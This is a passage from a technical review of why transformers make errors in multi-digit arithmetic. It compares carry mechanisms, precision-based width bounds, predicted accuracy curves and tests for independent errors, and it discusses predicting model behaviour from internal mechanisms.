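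The remaining errors were almost always off by one and mostly affected the two middle digits. If they come from small errors in the angle, accuracy on eight-digit numbers can be roughly estimated. With 89% accuracy, each of those two digits is wrong about 5.5% of the time. For eight-digit numbers, the carries cover about twice the range, so neighbouring carries would be half as far apart on the ring. The same noise would then cause an error in each affected digit about 34% of the time, and accuracy would be below 45% even if only two digits were affected.

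Satariyan and colleagues point out that the errors could also come from the circle on which the network represents the ten digits. That circle holds the same ten digits however long the numbers are, so the error rate in each column could stay the same as numbers get longer. Training a network on longer numbers would distinguish between the two explanations, but they tested only one length and one size of network.

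Transformers also learn the middle digits last when each column has only one product of two digits. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained transformers to multiply 40- and 50-digit numbers by one digit, and they learned the answer from both ends at once. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) found that the units digit and the leading digit were the easiest in the same kind of problem. The units digit needs no carry, and the leading digit needs only the carry. So the number of products in a column probably makes the middle digits harder, but it can't be the only reason they are hard.

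### How large a network has to be

The mechanisms above concern particular networks. In *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues instead prove what any transformer would need to multiply without written steps. Their results depend on precision, the number of bits the network uses for each internal value.

Suppose a transformer's precision, number of layers, base and maximum number of digits per token are all fixed. Then for any polynomial f, there are lengths n and l at which no such transformer with width less than f(n, l) can correctly give the lowest l digits of the product of two n-digit numbers, where l may be large enough to cover the whole product. Width is the length of the list of numbers the network keeps for each token. No fixed power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰, is therefore enough width at every length.

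If precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, a width proportional to n² is enough:

| Task | Fixed precision | Precision that grows logarithmically |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two n-digit numbers | width of order n² is enough | a fixed width is enough |
| Adding many n-digit numbers | no polynomial width is enough | a fixed width is enough |
| Multiplying two n-digit numbers | no polynomial width is enough | width of order n² is enough |

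The proof treats the network as a circuit. A transformer with fixed precision, a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can compute only what a shallow circuit of simple logic gates can. Such circuits can't decide whether most of the bits in a long string are ones. Anything that could multiply long numbers could be adapted to answer that question, so these transformers can't multiply long numbers either. Intuitively, a single neuron can't hold a large intermediate result, so the network has to spread it over more and more neurons.

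Feng and colleagues then trained networks with three and five layers on 51.2 million examples. In base 10, they compared 32-bit with 16-bit precision on products of two to five digits. The 16-bit networks did much worse, especially at three digits with three layers and at four digits with five layers. They also tested Llama-3.1-8B Instruct on products of up to five digits, and its accuracy fell significantly when they reduced its precision from 16 bits to 4.

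The 16-bit networks may have struggled at the lengths they did because their number format, bfloat16, can represent every whole number only up to 256. The total in a middle column can reach 260 for three-digit operands and 350 for four-digit ones. The 32-bit format can represent every whole number up to about 16.8 million. But most column totals are much smaller than the maximum, and a network can divide a total among several neurons, so the match with the 256 limit could be a coincidence.

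The experiments agree with the theorem in direction, but the theorem doesn't predict their results. 16-bit and 32-bit formats both have fixed precision, but Feng and colleagues treat 32 bits as the logarithmic case because models read up to about 100,000 tokens, and the base-2 logarithm of 100,000 is about 17. By that measure, a 16-bit format is only about one bit short of logarithmic precision.

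A bound of this kind also falls far short of predicting an accuracy curve. Under the theorem, a network that gets one product wrong out of trillions fails, just like one that gets them all wrong. The theorem guarantees failure at some length, but that length could be five digits or five million. A width of order n² guarantees that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them, so it doesn't establish how large a model needs to be in practice. The two-layer networks of Bai and colleagues scored 1% or 100% at the same width, depending on how they were trained.

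## The predicted curves compared

Most proposed mechanisms imply a definite accuracy curve, given a few added assumptions. The table also lists the number of fitted constants in each curve.

| Mechanism | Where researchers found it | Accuracy on L digits | Fitted constants | Tested on | Role of model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-column lookahead | Inside a one-layer network | about 0.9955^(L−2) | 0 | Failures of one five-digit network | A second layer removes the limit |
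| One-column lookahead (Baeumel and colleagues) | Internals and answers | 0.95^(L−1) | 0 | Mostly three-digit sums | Disputed |
| Separate circuit for each digit | Internals | p^L, where p is the accuracy on one digit | 1 | GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and small networks | None |
| Loss on each token | Scaling of loss, no circuit | exp(−k(N/c)^α) for k tokens and N parameters | 2 | Four sizes of GPT-3 | Sets the whole curve |
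| Noisy carry (Wen and colleagues) | Internals and answers | (1 − 0.8s)^(L−1), where s is the noise | 1 | Three numbers of 10 or 12 digits | None derived |
| Close carries (Bie and colleagues) | Answers | (1 − 0.19p)^L, where p is the error rate per close carry | 1 | Position of the first mistake | None |
| Misaligned tokens (Bie and colleagues) | Answers | Repeats every three digits if tokens hold three | 0 for the period, height not predicted | Sums of 1 to 100 digits | None |
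| Attention errors (*A model of errors in transformers*) | Answers | P(χ²_q < q/(rL²)) | 2 | Eight tasks, three models | None derived |
| Learned heuristics | Internals | h^(L/3), where h is the coverage for one three-digit token | 1 | One-token answers | More rules, in theory |
| Errors in digit products (multiplication) | The written method | (1 − ε)^(L²) | 1 | GPT-4 and Gemma 4 E2B | None |

Only the two lookahead curves have no fitted constants. They match measurements fairly well on short sums, but the one-column curve is far too high for Mistral-7B at 20 digits. Nearly all the curves that researchers have tested on long numbers contain constants fitted to the results. The three-digit period is not fitted, because it comes from the tokenizer.

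### Curves that agree at 20 digits

Suppose a model gets 90% of 20-digit sums right. If errors are independent and equally likely in every column, this determines its accuracy at every other length. The attention-error formula also determines its accuracy at other lengths once q is chosen. With q = 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(rL²)), and 90% accuracy at 20 digits requires r ≈ 0.0011.

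| Operand length | Independent errors | Attention errors, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | almost 100% |
| 15 | 92% | 98% |
| 20 | 90% | 90% |
| 30 | 85% | 64% |
| 40 | 81% | 44% |
| 100 | 59% | 9% |

The curve for independent errors falls to half accuracy at about 132 digits and the other curve at about 36, but up to 20 digits they are never more than about six percentage points apart. A small test on short sums can't tell them apart, because a model with independent errors would get twenty 10-digit sums all correct about one time in three. With 200 sums of 10 digits, there should be about ten mistakes if errors are independent and none if the other curve is right, but a few mistakes from an unrelated cause would make the result unclear. At 40 digits, even 50 sums would usually be enough to tell the curves apart.

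The gap depends on q. With q = 1, the attention formula gives 59% at 40 digits and 26% at 100. These values are closer to the curve for independent errors but still clearly different from it.

Testing longer sums doesn't help distinguish mechanisms whose predicted curves have the same shape. With a one-column lookahead, a noisy carry, independent close-carry errors or a constant error rate on each digit, accuracy falls exponentially as sums get longer. Only the rate of decline differs, and for most of these mechanisms a fitted constant sets it.

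Comparing sums of the same length would be more informative. One set of 40-digit sums could have no close carries, and another could have 15 in each sum. If a model got 90% of ordinary 20-digit sums right, and its only mistakes were independent close-carry errors, it should solve all of the first set and about 66% of the second. The attention account doesn't involve carries, so it implies that both sets are about equally hard. The digits in the two sets would have to be equally varied, since repetitive numbers might be easier or harder for other reasons.

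Tokenization adds a third shape, a curve that falls and rises repeatedly. Suppose a model makes the independent errors in the table and also misaligns the numbers in 2% of sums when the numbers' length is a multiple of three, and in 8% otherwise. Its accuracy would be 74% at 41 digits and 79% at 42. Neither smooth curve can rise like this, whatever its constants.

The choice of lengths can hide the pattern. A test at 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 digits would miss it completely, because none of these is a multiple of three. Averaging over ten neighbouring lengths, as Bie and colleagues do when they plot overall accuracy, removes most of it. For some of their addition curves, Raju and Netrapalli merged each odd length with the next even one, which would blur the pattern in any model that reads digits in threes.

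### Are the errors independent?

Bie and colleagues found close-carry errors to be largely independent, while Raju and Netrapalli report that independent errors fit their data poorly. But the two studies tested different things:

| | Bie and colleagues | Raju and Netrapalli |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Adding two numbers of equal length | Eight tasks, including plain addition |
| Prompt for addition | Asks for just the answer | Asks for the answer after a keyword and gives a solved example |
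| Reasoning before the answer | Not stated | Switched on |
| Models | Six, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 |
| Mistakes included | Close-carry errors only | All |
| Lengths | Sums with 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits | A range of lengths for each task |
| Result compared with theory | Position of the first mistake | Share of answers entirely right |

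The difference in lengths probably matters most. The product curve assumes that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate. Whole-answer accuracy at many lengths tests both assumptions together, so a bad fit doesn't show which one is wrong. The position of the first mistake mainly tests independence.

A single model could therefore produce both results. Suppose the model that gets 90% right at 20 digits and 44% at 40 makes only independent close-carry errors. Its error rate per close carry would have to be about 3% at 20 digits, 11% at 40 and 13% at 75. The product curve would fit its accuracies badly, but in 75-digit sums its first mistakes would fall exactly where independence predicts.

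The position test could still detect errors that cluster in certain problems. Suppose a model never misses a close carry in half of the problems and misses 20% of them in the other half. Its first mistake would come at the first of the 15 close carries in 10% of all problems, and at the last in 0.4%. Independent errors with the same overall failure rate would give 4.3% and 2.3%. Among 440 problems, 44 rather than 19 would have their first mistake at the first close carry, a difference that should be visible. The close match for Gemma 3 27B is therefore good evidence against strong clustering of this kind. But Raju and Netrapalli didn't test Gemma, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both studies tested, mostly makes misalignment errors, which the position test leaves out.

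The case for dependent errors is weaker. Apart from their argument about wrong keys, Raju and Netrapalli rely on the poor fit of the product curve, but the curve would also fit poorly if the error rate rose with length. Their formula doesn't require dependence either, because it describes only the largest error in each answer. Both studies are compatible with errors that are roughly independent within a sum but more common in longer sums.

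The answers Bie and colleagues collected could test this. Their 10,000 sums should include about 500 with exactly 5 close carries and about 500 with exactly 10. Comparing the error rates at 5, 10 and 15 close carries would show whether the rate rises with length. Running the same sums with reasoning on and off would show whether reasoning explains the difference between the two studies instead.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and misaligned numbers

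Raju and Netrapalli suspect that a switch between algorithms made their formula fail on Gemini 2.5 Pro's plain addition. Misalignment, Pro's most common mistake, could also explain the failure.

A constant rate of misalignment would lower accuracy by the same factor at every length, so it wouldn't produce an erratic curve. The rate would have to jump from one length to another, and nobody has explained why it should in Pro, which appears to read single digits and showed no three-digit cycle.

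The curve that Raju and Netrapalli fitted to Pro is also informative, even though the individual points are scattered widely around it. With their values of r and q, it compares with a constant error rate as follows:

| Operand length | Formula fitted to Pro | Constant error rate, matched at 20 digits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 94% |
| 20 | 88% | 88% |
| 40 | 76% | 78% |
| 80 | 65% | 61% |

On average, Pro's accuracy seems to decline almost as it would if errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate. This comparison is weak evidence, because the fit is bad and because Hou and colleagues, using other prompts, could reject an exponential decline for the same model.

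Another possible explanation is a typo in the solved example of a prompt used for some of the Pro data. Raju and Netrapalli found similar accuracy with and without the typo, so it is probably not the cause. Anyone can check this using a flag in their published data.

If those data include the full answers, one could apply the misalignment test that Bie and colleagues use, remove the misaligned answers, and fit the formula to the rest. If the remaining curve were as erratic as before, misalignment could not be the main explanation. A smooth curve would support that explanation, although Pro might still misalign numbers only at some lengths because it changes algorithm.

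A new experiment could separate these causes better by giving Pro the digits already paired by column but leaving the method open. If misaligning digits causes the erratic accuracy, pairing them should make accuracy much steadier. If Pro changes its method with length, accuracy could stay erratic.

### Several causes in one curve

Models make more than one kind of mistake, but a formula for just one kind can seem to fit their overall accuracy. Suppose independent close-carry errors cause mistakes in 5% of a model's 20-digit sums, and attention errors with q = 2 independently cause mistakes in another 5%. The model would get 90% right at 20 digits, 68% at 30, 48% at 40 and 9% at 100. A model with only attention errors that also got 90% right at 20 digits would get 64%, 44% and 9% at the longer lengths. With 100 sums at each length, chance alone can produce differences this large, so the attention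 formula would seem to fit well even though carries caused half of the mistakes at 20 digits.

Looking inside the model can help to separate the causes. Wen and colleagues recalculated Qwen3-4B's answer digits from two probes, one for the column sum and one for the carry. This gave 86.7% of digits right, about the same as the model itself. Supplying the true carry raised that to 96.0%, while supplying the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%. The carry is therefore the larger problem, but not the only one. In the model's activity, mistakes where the probe read the wrong column sum were scattered and didn't follow the pattern of the carry errors. A noise curve fitted to all of the mistakes would combine two different failures. (The probes make some mistakes of their own, so the percentages don't measure the two causes exactly.)

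Variation between problems bends the curve the other way. Suppose a model uses a good method for half of its sums, with an error rate of 0.2% per digit, and a poor one for the rest, with an error rate of 3%. It would get 75% right at 20 digits, 61% at 40 and 43% at 100. A constant error rate that also gave 75% at 20 digits would give 57% at 40 and 24% at 100. The average of the two methods' exponential curves isn't itself exponential, because almost all the sums the model still gets right at 100 digits are ones where it used the good method. If errors also became more common with length, the two effects could partly cancel and leave a curve that looked exponential.

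Extrapolation fails if the model changes its method at some length. Suppose a model gets 0.1% of digits wrong in sums of up to 20 digits, then switches to a method that gets 1% wrong in longer sums. Its 98% accuracy on 20-digit sums would predict 96% at 40 digits, but its accuracy there would be 67%. Testing more sums of up to 20 digits would not reveal the switch. A switch could also improve accuracy, for example if the model starts writing out its working.

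Knowledge of a mechanism could be most useful here, because it might show when a model switches methods. If researchers can read the model's working, they could also sort its answers by method before fitting any curves. Prescribing a procedure, as Raju and Netrapalli did, avoids the switch, but the resulting curve describes that procedure rather than what the model does without one.

### A controlled test of prediction from internals

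*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that interpretations should predict failures that existing tests miss, so that researchers can design harder tests for a particular model. Such predictions are hard to check with one large model. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* instead used 270 small transformers trained on strings of brackets. All classified familiar strings almost perfectly but followed different rules on unfamiliar ones.

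Li, Kaufmann and colleagues used only familiar strings to look for attention heads that tracked where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Of the two- and three-layer models with such a head, 96% mostly followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. However, about a third of the models that followed the rule had no such head.

The researchers also compared this method, which uses the heads, with a much simpler one that uses the number of layers and the training settings without looking inside the models. Given one model that nests and one that doesn't, the method using the heads ranked the nesting model higher 85% of the time and the simpler method did so 95% of the time, where guessing would manage 50%. But for combinations of layers and settings that the predictor had never seen, the simpler method dropped to 54%, while the one using the heads reached 73%.

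A forecast for arithmetic should likewise be compared with a simple extrapolation from the model's accuracy on shorter sums, or from the accuracy of smaller models in the same family. Knowing the mechanism is useful if it leads to better predictions than extrapolation does. This is most likely where extrapolation fails, such as at a new token boundary or after the method of calculation changes.

The bracket experiment also casts some doubt on the usual way of testing circuits. When Li and colleagues forced all heads to spread their attention evenly, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but behaviour on unfamiliar strings often changed a lot. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24), so disabling a head on three-digit sums may reveal little about what that head does at 50 digits. Some models followed the nesting rule more closely without the attention pattern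 that had predicted it, which shows that a pattern can predict what a model will do without causing it.
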